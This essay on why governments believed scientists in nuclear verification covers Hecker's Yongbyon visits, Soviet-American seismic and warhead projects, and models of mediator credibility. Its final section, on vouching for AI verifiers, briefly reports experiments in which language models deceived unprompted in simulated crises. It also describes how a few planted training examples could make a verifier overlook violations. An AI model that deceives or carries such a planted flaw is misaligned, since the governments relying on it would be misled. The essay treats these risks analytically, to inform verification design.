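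Hecker returned to Yongbyon in August 2007, a few weeks after North Korea had shut down its plutonium plants and let IAEA inspectors back in. When he went back in February 2008, North Korean workers were disabling the plants under American supervision, in exchange for fuel oil and diplomatic concessions. What he reported from these visits was easier to rely on because other outsiders were now watching the site. On the 2008 visit, his hosts also let him photograph the cut pipes and dismantled furnaces. Joel Wit, a former State Department official who went with him that year, told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that he had not seen such good cooperation in ten years of visiting the site.

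Hecker's trip report appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). By North Korea's count, it had completed 10 of 12 steps. It was deliberately slowing the removal of fuel from the reactor because, it said, the other governments were behind with their deliveries. Officials told Hecker they had declared 30 kilograms of plutonium to the United States. He estimated 40 to 50 kilograms, and the difference was enough for about two or three bombs. He thought North Korea's figure was plausible but would take a lot of cooperation to verify, including access to production records and waste.

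The officials also considered the question of uranium enrichment settled. They had shown American specialists some suspicious aluminium tubes at a missile factory and let them take samples. When Hecker raised reports that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold them centrifuges, they replied, "that's your story". He pointed out that the story came from Pakistan's president. North Korea had handed over the tube samples and copies of Yongbyon's production records to prove its good faith, but both later turned out to carry traces of highly enriched uranium.

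### Two thousand centrifuges

In April 2009 the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea responded by expelling the inspectors and American technicians. It said it would build its own light-water reactor, the usual type for generating electricity, and make the enriched uranium fuel for it.

In early November 2010 Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy who had been on the 2004 trip, visited Yongbyon and heard that an enrichment plant existed. Foreign Ministry officials were surprised that anyone had told him, according to Crail in *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. Pritchard advised them to show the plant to international inspectors, or at least to Hecker, because otherwise nobody would believe it was peaceful. They chose to show it to Hecker, who told Guinnessy in *Visiting North Korea* that the invitation rested on seven years of groundwork.

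On 12 November he went to Yongbyon with Lewis and Robert Carlin, a Stanford colleague and former US government analyst of North Korea. Hecker (2010) reported in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that from a second-floor window they looked down on two halls, each about 50 metres long, filled with rows of centrifuges. He had expected a few dozen centrifuges at most. He wrote that the control room would have fitted into any modern American plant, whereas the reactor's control room looked decades old.

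The tour was far more restricted than the one in 2004. The chief process engineer said he had not wanted to show the Americans the plant, but his superiors had ordered him to. He volunteered nothing and hurried them through. The hosts allowed photographs only outside the guest house. The engineer said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges and was already making fuel for the new reactor. Hecker had no chance to confirm that the machines were running. His hosts said they had finished the plant only days earlier, and it usually takes much longer to get that many centrifuges working together.

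Hecker had been in the building in February 2008, when it was a fuel-rod factory and he checked its disabled equipment. Americans had stayed on the site until April 2009, so the North Koreans had turned it into an enrichment plant in about 19 months without anyone outside noticing. Hecker concluded that they must have built and tested the centrifuges somewhere else first.

### Checking the claimed capacity

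The engineer told Hecker that the plant could perform 8,000 separative work units a year, producing uranium with an average of 3.5 per cent uranium-235 and leaving waste with 0.27 per cent. The separative work unit measures how much sorting an enrichment plant has to do. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and the plant splits it into a richer product and poorer waste. Making the product richer or leaving less uranium-235 in the waste takes more work.

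The amount of work follows from a standard formula. For uranium in which a fraction *x* is uranium-235, engineers calculate a value

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

They multiply the value of the product and of the waste by their masses, add the two and subtract the same figure for the natural uranium that went in. The result is the separative work. With the engineer's figures for enrichment and waste, it comes out as follows:

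| Product | Natural uranium needed per kilogram | Work units per kilogram | Yearly output from 8,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel, 3.5% uranium-235 | 7.3 kg | 4.6 | 1.7 tonnes |
| Bomb uranium, 90% uranium-235 | 203 kg | about 200 | 40 kg |

Hecker himself estimated that the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of reactor fuel or up to 40 kilograms of bomb uranium a year. Two tonnes is a little high for fuel enriched to 3.5 per cent but would be right for 3.2 per cent, which was within the plant's target range. The reactor needed 4 tonnes for its first load, so the plant could supply it in two to two and a half years. Forty kilograms of bomb uranium would be enough for one or two weapons.

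The claimed capacity is also consistent with the centrifuges the engineer described. It works out at four units per centrifuge, while Hecker estimated that Iran was getting about one unit from each of its older centrifuges, which had aluminium rotors. The engineer said the North Korean rotors contained iron. This suggested the second-generation Pakistani design, whose steel rotors can spin faster.

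The numbers are therefore believable, but they don't show what the plant was for. Enriching uranium to 3.5 per cent takes about three-quarters of the work needed to make bomb material. When Hecker said that other countries would worry about this, a senior official replied that anyone could tell from the control-room monitors that the plant was set up for reactor fuel. But Hecker's guides had moved him past the monitors too quickly for him to read them.

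### The denial of 2004

In January 2004 Kim had told the delegation that North Korea had no enrichment programme, no equipment for one and no scientists trained for it. Lewis offered him a way to soften the denial, suggesting that North Korea might have some equipment without a programme, but Kim declined. Officials repeated the denial on each of Hecker's next five trips.

After the 2010 visit, Hecker believed that North Korea had been working on enrichment for decades and had sped up after it began dealing with Khan in the 1990s. Hecker (2010) recalled in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there had been a hint of this in 2004, when a Yongbyon official told one of his colleagues about a centrifuge programme in the 1980s. The official said they had dropped it after succeeding with plutonium, and the North Koreans later retracted even that. Hecker did not mention the remark in his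 public testimony, though he may have done so in the closed session. It would have helped senators judge Kim's denial.

Hecker never vouched for North Korea's denial that it had an enrichment program, and he told the senators that he could not substantiate it. He also warned them that a hidden enrichment plant would be hard to find. Six years later, the North Koreans showed him a plant that nobody had found, which confirmed his warning.

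A guided visit can provide good evidence that something exists, but it can show that something is absent only if the visitor can search everywhere it might be. Hecker could search a pool of water reasonably well, but he could not search all of North Korea. Even regular access to a site may not be enough if it ends, as the Americans' access did in 2009. A visitor who sees a machine for a few minutes also cannot easily tell whether it is working.

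Before the 2010 visit, analysts who had never been to Yongbyon judged North Korea's enrichment program more accurately than Hecker did. In October that year, Albright and Paul Brannan concluded from North Korea's purchases of metals and parts that it could build at least a pilot plant. Hecker had expected only a small research facility. He may have had other reasons for his doubts, but he still held them after six trips to North Korea. A country can control what a visitor sees more easily than it can hide all its foreign purchases.

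The 2010 tour helped Hecker estimate what he had not seen. If the North Koreans had developed their centrifuges elsewhere, they probably had a second plant, and he warned that it might be making uranium for bombs. He doubted that they could expand quickly, because he thought they still had to import many of the materials and parts.

### The charge that he was a messenger

One objection to all these visits is that North Korea was using Hecker to deliver its messages, which he did not dispute. In *Return trip to North Korea* (Hecker, 2010), his slides for a Washington briefing on 23 November 2010, he wrote that his hosts had "a specific message for each visit". A month later he described himself and his colleagues as "credible messengers" whom North Korea had used to tell the world about its centrifuges. He later wrote in *What I found in Yongbyon and Why It Matters* (2011) that the purpose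 of the 2004 visit had been to tell Washington that North Korea had the bomb.

Sometimes the visitors openly carried messages back to Washington. In 2008 the aide travelling with Hecker asked North Korean officials what they wanted to tell the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about a missed deadline for declaring their nuclear programmes. They gave him three points to take back: the negotiators understood each other, the delay was technical and both sides were working hard to resolve it.

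Hecker's defence is that the information was worth having, whatever his hosts' motives for sharing it. The strongest evidence for this is that he did not simply pass on their message. In 2004 they wanted him to confirm that they had a nuclear deterrent, but he confirmed only that they could probably make plutonium metal. In 2010 they wanted the world to see a peaceful fuel plant. He reported the plant, but also warned that there was probably a second one and drew attention to North Korea's dealings with Libya and Syria. American officials could not have learned as much from satellites, which had photographed the plant's new blue roof but had not shown what was under it.

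The objection is still partly right, because an honest witness can report everything he sees and give his audience the impression his hosts wanted. North Korea chose when to reveal the plutonium and the centrifuges, each time to strengthen its negotiating position. Kim told the delegation in 2004 that delay was bad for the United States because North Korea's arsenal could grow. Showing the Americans an empty fuel pool made that threat more convincing.

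Hecker was also more willing in 2010 than in 2004 to accept his hosts' account of their purposes. In his first report, a week after the visit, he wrote that the centrifuge plant and the new reactor seemed designed mainly for civilian power. In December he judged that North Korea had pursued enrichment mainly for military reasons, or at best for both military and civilian ones. He still expected this plant to make reactor fuel, partly because his hosts had been willing to show it to him. That is weak evidence, because a country with a secret military plant would have good reason to show visitors a civilian one. Hecker had raised the possibility in his own slides that the reactor was a "cover story".

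By then he was also giving political advice. He and Carlin briefed Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, on 23 November, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Hinge Points*. In his trip report he argued that military action was out of the question, tighter sanctions were a dead end and engagement was the only hope. He proposed that North Korea build no more bombs, build no better ones and export nothing, and that the United States address North Korea's insecurity in return. This may have been sensible, but it was close to what his hosts wanted Washington to hear. In 2004 he had confined his testimony to technical matters, which made it easier for senators with opposing views to rely on it.

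### After the last visit

The 2010 trip was Hecker's last. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009 and monitors the nuclear sites mainly by satellite. Hecker's technical judgements have held up well. He called the 2012 target for finishing the light-water reactor unrealistic, and the IAEA saw no signs that the reactor was running until late 2023. Researchers publicly identified a second suspected enrichment plant in 2018, at Kangson near Pyongyang. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency was monitoring construction of a similar building at Yongbyon.

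In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among long rows of centrifuges. State media did not name the site, and it is unconfirmed whether any of the pictures show the halls Hecker saw. The photographs are good evidence that North Korea has a large enrichment programme. But the government chose what to show, as it would on a guided tour, and outsiders cannot ask the engineers questions.

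Hecker had less success in judging North Korea's intentions. After his 2007 and 2008 visits he was convinced that its leaders were ready to give up making plutonium if the other governments kept their promises, and in December 2010 he thought events had confirmed this. In April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart the plutonium reactor. This doesn't prove that he was wrong in 2008, because his judgement was conditional and each side blamed the other for breaking the deal. But it does show that judging a government's intentions is much less certain than counting disabled furnaces.

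In January 2024 he and Carlin went much further, arguing in an article for 38 North, a website about North Korea, that Kim Jong Un had given up on better relations with the United States and had made a strategic decision to go to war. The article attracted wide attention, partly because both men had long favoured engagement and were not known as alarmists. Many other specialists were unconvinced. Some pointed out that North Korea was sending large numbers of artillery shells to Russia, which would be strange if it expected to need them soon.

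No war broke out that year, but Carlin and Hecker had said they did not know when or how Kim would act. Their argument depended mainly on how they interpreted North Korean speeches and policy. Carlin had spent decades studying such statements, but Hecker's expertise in plutonium gave readers little reason to trust him more than other experts about what Kim had decided.

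## Why the scientists were believed

In 2004, senators from both parties accepted what Hecker told them about North Korea's plutonium, but twenty years later many specialists did not accept his warning that Kim Jong Un had decided to go to war. Hecker was better known by then, so his reputation alone cannot explain why people believed him in 2004.

Governments could also accept a finding and do nothing about it. During the 1989 experiment on the *Slava*, a senior Soviet negotiator told the American visitors that Moscow would remove nuclear warheads from its surface ships, without verification, if Washington did the same. Cochran recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that he took the offer to General Colin Powell, who turned it down. Two years later, after a change in the politics but not in the physics, both countries removed the warheads anyway.

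| Case | Who sent the scientists | What they could check themselves | Who else held the data | What the host wanted | Who protected them at home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958–59 | Their governments | Calculations, and recordings of a few explosions | Both delegations, though the underground tests were American | No host; Moscow wanted a ban first, Washington a working system first | Their governments, as long as they followed instructions | Agreement in 1958, broken by new data; no total ban |
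| Kazakhstan stations, 1986–88 | NRDC and the Soviet Academy | Ground motion, except during Soviet tests | Both teams | To show that a test ban could be verified | Velikhov and Gorbachev; private donors and some members of Congress | Recordings widely accepted; political effect uncertain |
| American and Russian laboratories, 1988–2014 | Government laboratories | Two nuclear tests, joint experiments, and sites they could enter | Both sides for joint work; Russia alone for most of its weapons complex | Money, respect and, later, equal treatment | Mikhailov; Hecker, Curtis and Congress | Better security at many sites; most of the weapons complex stayed closed |
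| Warhead measurement, 1989–2002 | NRDC and the Soviet Academy, then governments and the IAEA | One warhead's radiation; later, only a yes or no | Both teams in 1989; later, nobody outside the barrier | Limits on naval missiles, then credit for giving up plutonium without revealing secrets | Gorbachev, then ministers who soon left office | Detection worked at short range; no inspections |
| American and Chinese laboratories, 1994–99 | Government laboratories | A demonstration at a civilian institute | China alone for its weapons complex and past tests | Better basic science | Curtis, until 1997 | Ended by a spying scandal |
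| Yongbyon, 2004–10 | A private delegation | Whatever Hecker could see, hold or ask about | North Korea alone, except in 2007–09 | To prove it had a deterrent, then a peaceful enrichment plant | Nobody officially; senators of both parties praised him | Facts accepted; a hidden programme missed until the hosts revealed it |

### What a report is worth

How far a report should change a listener's mind depends partly on how often the speaker would make it if it were false. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a foreign plant has made plutonium, and a scientist comes home and says that it has. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives

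new belief = (0.30 × chance of the report if true) ÷ (0.30 × chance of the report if true + 0.70 × chance of the report if false).

A careful scientist might make this report 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. The senator's belief should then rise to 89 per cent (0.285 ÷ 0.320). But if the scientist would say it 60 per cent of the time anyway, perhaps because he is gullible or wants to please his hosts, it should rise only to 40 per cent (0.285 ÷ 0.705). Both scientists are equally good at recognising real plutonium, and they differ only in their false alarms. The numbers are invented, as are those for the two other speakers below:

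| Speaker | Makes the report if true | Makes the report if false | Senator's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful witness | 95% | 5% | 89% |
| Witness who would often say it anyway | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Advocate who says it regardless | 95% | 95% | 30% |
| Witness who dislikes the conclusion | 50% | 1% | 96% |

The reluctant witness stays silent in about half of the real cases, but he is the most convincing when he speaks. A second careful witness who independently reached the same conclusion would raise the senator's confidence from 89 per cent to more than 99 per cent. A second witness on the same guided tour would add much less, because whatever fooled the first could fool him too.

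A listener might expect few false alarms from a scientist for several reasons. The scientist may have a reputation to lose, his colleagues may be able to catch nonsense, others may be able to repeat his results, or he may be saying something he would rather not say. His reliability may also have hardly mattered because the government he spoke to already wanted to hear his message.

### Reputation

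Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, used a mathematical model to work out when a go-between can build trust. Two parties would both gain from cooperating, but each fears that the other will take advantage of it. The go-between knows something about how each party has behaved before, and can vouch for that party or warn the other about it. If she deals with them only once and cares only about getting them to cooperate, she will vouch for both whatever she knows, so neither should believe her. But if she wants to be hired again, and nobody will hire her after she has vouched for a cheat, she has a reason to be honest. That reason can outweigh a limited bias towards one side. Kydd (2006) reached the same conclusion about reputation in the published version.

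The American and Russian weapons laboratories come closest to this model. With each contract, Los Alamos could see whether Sarov had delivered the work, Sarov could see whether Los Alamos had paid, and both had future contracts to lose. Their cooperation is the best evidence that repeated dealings build trust. But the 1988 yield measurements came before most of the friendships, and the two sides accepted them while guards were still arguing with visitors about where they could walk.

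A speaker's reputation can keep him honest only about things the listener will eventually find out. North Korean officials repeatedly told Hecker during his trips that they had no enrichment programme, and they lost little by saying so because he could not check.

The Geneva talks are evidence against the reputation explanation. The experts agreed in less than eight weeks in 1958, when few of them knew their counterparts well, but quarrelled when some of the same people met again the next year. The Chinese exchange failed in a different way. Hecker and his Chinese colleagues still thought well of each other afterwards, but they no longer had permission to act on that.

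### Methods that expose mistakes

A good reputation can also help a mistake spread. In 1987 Gorbachev wanted a treaty to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea and needed a way to verify it. The physicist Roald Sagdeev, who then ran the Soviet Space Research Institute, recalls in Peace Magazine that the director of a geochemistry institute told Velikhov he could detect warheads on ships from miles away. Argon atoms in the air that absorb neutrons from a warhead become radioactive argon-41, which has a half-life of about two hours, so a ship carrying warheads should leave a radioactive trail.

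Sagdeev said they should first calculate whether such a signal would stand out from the natural background. Velikhov agreed, but in his excitement he had already told Gorbachev. Von Hippel recalls that Gorbachev then announced the breakthrough to the world. Argon makes up only about 1 per cent of air, so it would absorb few of a warhead's neutrons. Several Soviet scientists, including the director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, wrote to Gorbachev that the method could not work, but Sagdeev says the bureaucracy kept the letter from reaching him.

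Sagdeev asked von Hippel to help fix the problem, and they began a joint study of how to detect warheads. According to Cochran, the institute director brought his equipment to the *Slava* in 1989, and it failed. Gorbachev had believed a false claim because he trusted the man who brought it to him, but other physicists could tell it was false because they knew how to do the calculation and test the equipment.

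Shared methods also helped visitors who had little time. When Velikhov took Cochran's party to the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk, the hosts let them into the building for only a few minutes. Cochran recalls that they looked at the spacing of the receivers. This depends on the radar's wavelength, so they could work out that its frequency was too low for directing a missile defence. Moving the receivers would have been harder for the Soviet government than giving a false account of the radar's purpose.

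A mediator needs this kind of independent information. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) points out that a government that would bluff its rival would also bluff a mediator whom the rival trusts, so a mediator who only passes on what each side tells her solves nothing. Hecker's knowledge of plutonium let him test the Yongbyon engineers' answers when he asked about density and alloys.

Political scientists call a network of recognised experts with this kind of shared knowledge an epistemic community. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, required its members also to share values, agree on what counts as good evidence and want the same policy. The 1988 measurements suggest that agreeing on a result doesn't require wanting the same policy, since Moscow wanted to end nuclear testing and Washington wanted to continue. Wanting the same policy may even make experts less convincing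 to outsiders. NRDC and its Soviet partners had written their support for a test ban into their agreement, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that they would announce a success whatever they found.

Shared scientific knowledge did not save the Geneva agreement either. The experts of 1959 accepted the same laws of physics but, unlike the teams of 1988, had not agreed beforehand on which measurements would count. Scientists can use a shared method to catch a physically impossible claim, but they find it much harder to settle a dispute when the data have several reasonable interpretations.

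### Results that others could repeat

The Kazakhstan stations are the strongest evidence that people believe what they can check for themselves. Anyone who had only NRDC's word would have had good reason to discount it. But the Office of Technology Assessment could look at the recordings, so it accepted the signals while doubting the project's more optimistic conclusions.

Los Alamos had checked Pavlovskii's claims in the same way by copying his generator.

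Hecker's 2004 visit shows that people will sometimes believe a result that nobody can repeat. But his main conclusions were modest and fitted what American officials already suspected, whereas a surprising claim would have needed better evidence.

A host may also refuse to collect or release data because others could reuse it, as China's test institute did when it turned down the project to record mining blasts. The problem is worse for warhead measurements. The Trilateral Initiative's long struggle to authenticate its measuring machine supports the view that repeatable results matter, because inspectors saw only a yes or a no and had to trust that the machine was right.

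### Unwelcome findings

The visitors to Krasnoyarsk reported that the radar would violate a treaty, which embarrassed their hosts, and that the Pentagon was wrong about its purpose, which embarrassed their own government. A group trying to please either side would have left out one of these findings. Livermore's testimony in 1987 that the Soviet record was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit was believable for a similar reason, since the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and wanted to keep testing them. In the terms of the Bayesian example, both were reluctant witnesses. Kydd mentions earlier work by the political scientist Randall Calvert, who likewise argued that advice is especially informative when it goes against the adviser's known leanings.

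But speaking against one's interest did not persuade the Soviet scientists at Geneva. Bethe's support for a test ban should have made him the most credible American in the room when he presented the decoupling theory, but they dismissed it. One likely reason is that they saw him first as a member of the American delegation, and the theory suited the American government's position well. A speaker gains credibility from an unwelcome finding only if the listener believes he would rather have reported something else.

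Hecker was believed in 2004 for a different quality, his restraint. He reported only what he had seen, which made false alarms less likely and gave his critics little to attack. He was not arguing against his own interests when he said that he had seen no bomb. The evidence for this explanation is fairly strong, because the senators singled out his refusal to speculate. However, they could still be misled by what his hosts had left out.

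### Whose side the messenger is on

Kydd argued that a neutral messenger is often not the most credible one when the message is a warning that the other side will fight unless it gets a concession, although most people would expect neutrality to add credibility. A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates his reasoning.

A government holds 60 per cent of a disputed territory. It can make sure of peace by giving up 20 percentage points, which would leave it with 40. If it gives up nothing and war follows, it will end up with 40 per cent on average, and the war will cost it as much as losing another 20 points. Its expected result from standing firm depends on the chance of war:

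- If the chance of war is 40 per cent, the result is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 44, which is better than conceding.
- If the chance of war is 60 per cent, the result is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (40 − 20) = 36, which is worse than conceding.

An adviser who shares the government's interests will therefore recommend a concession only if she thinks war is likely, so the government can learn something from her advice. A neutral mediator who cares only about preventing war will always recommend a concession, because it always reduces the risk of war, so the government learns nothing from her. An adviser can also be too biased. If she hates concessions even more than the government does, she will tell it to stand firm when it should concede.

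Kydd gives two real examples of mediation. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig admitted that he sympathised with Britain, so he would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Russia was friendly to Serbia, so Milosevic had more reason to believe the warning. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar doubts both that Russia was still on Milosevic's side and that the threat of invasion mattered.

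The statistical evidence is also uncertain. In a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 that Kydd cites, challenging states did worse when they were allied to the mediator. This fits the theory, but the mediators were often great powers, which may have pressured their allies instead of informing them.

The argument fits Hecker's first visit well. North Korea had an obvious reason to exaggerate its plutonium, but Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, did not. That became less true as he took up policy. By 2010 he was openly recommending engagement, and someone who wants Washington to negotiate may be tempted to stress the danger of delay. NRDC had the same possible motive to exaggerate from the start, so it needed recordings that other people could check more than Hecker needed a sample of the metal.

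Verification, however, is usually about whether a rival is keeping its promises, which is closer to Kydd's later model of trust. In a single encounter in that model, a go-between who favours one side can honestly warn that side about its rival. She cannot credibly tell the rival that her side is trustworthy, because she would be happy to see her side take advantage of the rival. She is credible to both sides only if she prefers no deal to one in which either side cheats.

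In some of the projects, no one had to persuade two hostile governments alone, because each government had its own scientists taking part. American and Soviet teams measured both explosions in 1988, and both countries' seismologists had the Kazakhstan recordings. At Geneva this arrangement made things worse, because each government's experts told it that the other side's experts were wrong.

### Permitted or persuasive?

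A sceptic could say that this gives the scientists too much credit. Governments decided who could travel, what they could see and whether anyone would act on their findings. On this view, the scientists were useful because they delivered messages that leaders had already chosen to send or were already willing to receive.

The Soviet archives contain good evidence that a Soviet scientist could speak in his personal capacity only after the party had discussed whether he should go. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, a leading figure in the Pugwash conferences, proposed a private meeting in Geneva to help resolve the technical disputes in the official test-ban talks. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites documents from the Communist Party's Central Committee showing that Fedorov, who had led the official Soviet delegation, and the president of the Academy wrote to the Committee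 to propose sending scientists. The party's Secretariat considered their participation on 23 February.

The Americans knew they were dealing with an official operation. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who took part in arms control talks in Moscow, recalls in Peace Magazine that the Soviet participants sometimes left the Americans alone in the room. Velikhov assured them that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them. Cochran says Velikhov was "using us" to help Gorbachev open up secret sites.

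Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, credited the scientists' personal credibility with winning them "an audience and a hearing". Von Hippel, however, told Peace Magazine that Soviet officials probably invited him partly because he chaired the Federation of American Scientists, which sounded as if it represented the whole profession but had 5,000 members. He thinks they used the misunderstanding to show their own public that American scientists supported Gorbachev.

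Evangelista argued that scientists and other campaigners had considerable influence on Soviet policy in the 1980s, particularly on nuclear testing and missile defence. But he found that after 1989, when they were freer to promote their ideas, they had less success in getting them adopted. This was probably because power had spread out. In 1986, a scientist could convince Gorbachev, who could impose a decision on everyone else. Later, scientists could reach more officials, but each had less power to get a policy adopted.

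The Kazakhstan stations fit this pattern well, but the laboratories fit it only partly, because their cooperation grew after the Soviet state collapsed. They still worked through Mikhailov's ministry, where his approval mattered a great deal.

The best evidence that scientists sometimes persuaded a government comes from missile defence. American scientists argued in 1964 that defences against missiles would not stop a determined enemy and would speed up the arms race. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, credits two senior Soviet scientists with helping to persuade their government of this. The government resisted at first. Sagdeev recalls that the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defence was moral and offence immoral, and that Soviet leaders took three or four years to change their minds. Adler traces the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to ideas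 that American experts developed, the American government adopted and Soviet officials later accepted. The Soviet government may also have worried about losing an expensive race, so the scientists were probably one influence among several.

The scientists had less success in influencing the American government than the Soviet one. In the 1980s Velikhov's committee published a book explaining how the Soviet Union could cheaply defeat Reagan's proposed missile defences. Von Hippel judged that the book had a negligible direct effect on the American debate but helped persuade Gorbachev not to build a rival system. Gorbachev had reason to welcome advice that would save money, but the Reagan administration did not want to hear that its programme would fail.

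Government interests are the best guide to when contacts began and ended across the six cases. The Kazakhstan project began when Gorbachev needed to show that a test ban could work, and the laboratories got money when Washington feared theft. The Trilateral Initiative stopped when new administrations lost interest, the Chinese exchange ended in a political scandal, and the Russian programme ended after the crisis in Ukraine. The scientists' measurements had not turned out to be wrong in any of these three cases. The exception is Geneva, where new measurements undermined the agreement.

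Governments' wishes are a much poorer guide to what the scientists said. North Korea wanted Hecker to confirm that it had a deterrent, and he declined. Velikhov also lost support at home because of his openness. Sagdeev recalls that in 1989 Gorbachev offered Velikhov the chair of the new parliament's defence committee, but the arms industry had Velikhov's name removed because it wanted its own candidate. Velikhov would probably not have made such enemies if he had only carried approved messages.

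The known cases probably make scientists look more influential than they usually are, because in most of them some powerful official had already said yes. Successful contacts produced recordings, books and testimony, while a refused visa or an unanswered letter usually left very little.

### Who wrote the record

Most of the detailed accounts come from people who took part. Hecker wrote or edited much of what outsiders know about Sarov, Mianyang and Yongbyon. Cochran and von Hippel are the main witnesses to the Kazakhstan and Black Sea projects. Their 2025 conversation in Peace Magazine was a tribute to their friend Velikhov soon after his death, so they had little reason to dwell on his mistakes, although they did tell the argon story.

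These accounts also change over time. In 1989 von Hippel wrote that he spoke with Velikhov in Copenhagen in September 1985, but he later put the conversation in October. He also wrote in 1989 that Sagdeev led the Soviet group that heard Cochran present his plan near Washington. Cochran remembers the leader as Andrei Kokoshin, a deputy chairman of Velikhov's committee.

In 2025 von Hippel suggested that Velikhov might have got the idea for the seismic stations from Cochran, through Kokoshin. But by Cochran's own 1989 account, he first presented the plan to the Soviet group in March 1986, about six months after Velikhov had described the idea in Copenhagen. The two men more likely thought of it separately.

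Small errors like these do not discredit the main story. A more serious worry is that participants naturally credit success to what they contributed, such as friendship, skill and courage. Officials tend to play a larger part in independent documents. The participants remember Velikhov outwitting the government over the seismic stations, but the Central Committee's resolution of July 1986 shows that the government approved them. The scientists also remember banquets in Russian cities where American auditors found closed buildings.

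Academic studies are only partly independent of the participants. Evangelista interviewed Velikhov in Moscow in 1992 and relied on conversations with Sagdeev, Rotblat and the president of von Hippel's federation. The people he thanked for comments included Christopher Paine, who had promoted a test ban in Congress. He also used party archives and officials' memoirs, which let him check some of what the scientists told him.

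Nobody can yet do the same for China or North Korea. Most of what outsiders know about the Chinese weapons scientists' view of the exchange comes from their American partners. The sources on Yongbyon are Hecker's reports, those of his companions and North Korea's official statements. There is no internal record of why Kim Gye Gwan's government chose Hecker or what it thought he had failed to notice.

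## Who could vouch for an AI verifier

In the nuclear cases, scientists vouched for physical things such as ground motion or a jar of metal. A government that relied on an AI system to check on its rival would need someone to vouch for software, which is harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Any trained expert could check the measurement. Nobody has a comparable way to examine an AI system and predict what harm it might do.

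Checking an agreement about AI is different from using AI to check an agreement. If two governments promised to declare every large training run, in which a developer uses thousands of chips to produce a new model, inspectors could check that promise without AI, using chip inventories, electricity records and computer logs. An AI verifier might check an agreement unrelated to AI, for example by searching satellite images for a hidden centrifuge plant. The two jobs overlap when checking an agreement about AI involves more material than people can read. A large data centre may handle millions of requests a day, and only another AI system could search many of them for forbidden uses.

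### What someone would have to attest

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on data. Anyone vouching for an AI verifier would have to answer for more than the weights:

| What the person attests | What could be wrong | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its training | Someone taught it to overlook certain violations | The data and code, and a repeat of the training |
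| Its weights | The host showed inspectors one model and runs another | A comparison of the two files |
| Its hardware | An altered chip changes the answers or leaks secrets | Signed messages from the chip; the same calculation on other chips |
| Its behaviour under deception | A party has found inputs that it misreads | Attempts by experts from both sides to fool it |

The weights are the easiest part of an AI verifier to check. Anyone with the file can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single digit of the file changes. If two governments get the same hash, they almost certainly have the same weights.

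Training is harder to vouch for because someone has to see the data. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, compares 31 arms control agreements and concludes that deep access to AI systems and their training data would be much harder to arrange than reporting rules.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes chips that can already show an outsider that they are genuine Nvidia products and which code is running in a protected part of them. This evidence is useful to a customer who trusts the manufacturer. But Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rival states would trust a manufacturer to resist its own government. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of trace impurities in its silicon,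 a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

An AI verifier's behaviour under deception is the hardest thing to vouch for. Some researchers try to work out from a model's weights how it reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. They also describe experiments in which Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in simulated crises and found deception that nobody had asked for. Role-playing a crisis is very different from sorting satellite images, so the experiments show only that deceptive behaviour is possible.

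The host would need its own assurance that the verifier could not leak secrets, as it did with the information barriers for warheads.

### What both sides could check together

The two governments could build a modest verifier from data that both had examined, without showing each other their best models. Each could repeat the training on its own chips. If both got the same hash for the weights, each would know that the weights came from the agreed data and code.

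Exact repetition is difficult because computers round their results, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. Cankaya describes a project called Verde that controlled the order of calculation and got identical results from already trained language models on several kinds of Nvidia chip. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has repeated a large training run exactly on both American and Chinese chips.

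Even if both governments trained the model and got identical weights, they could not be sure the training data was sound. A few planted examples among millions might teach the model to overlook a certain kind of camouflage, and both governments' copies would then have the same flaw.

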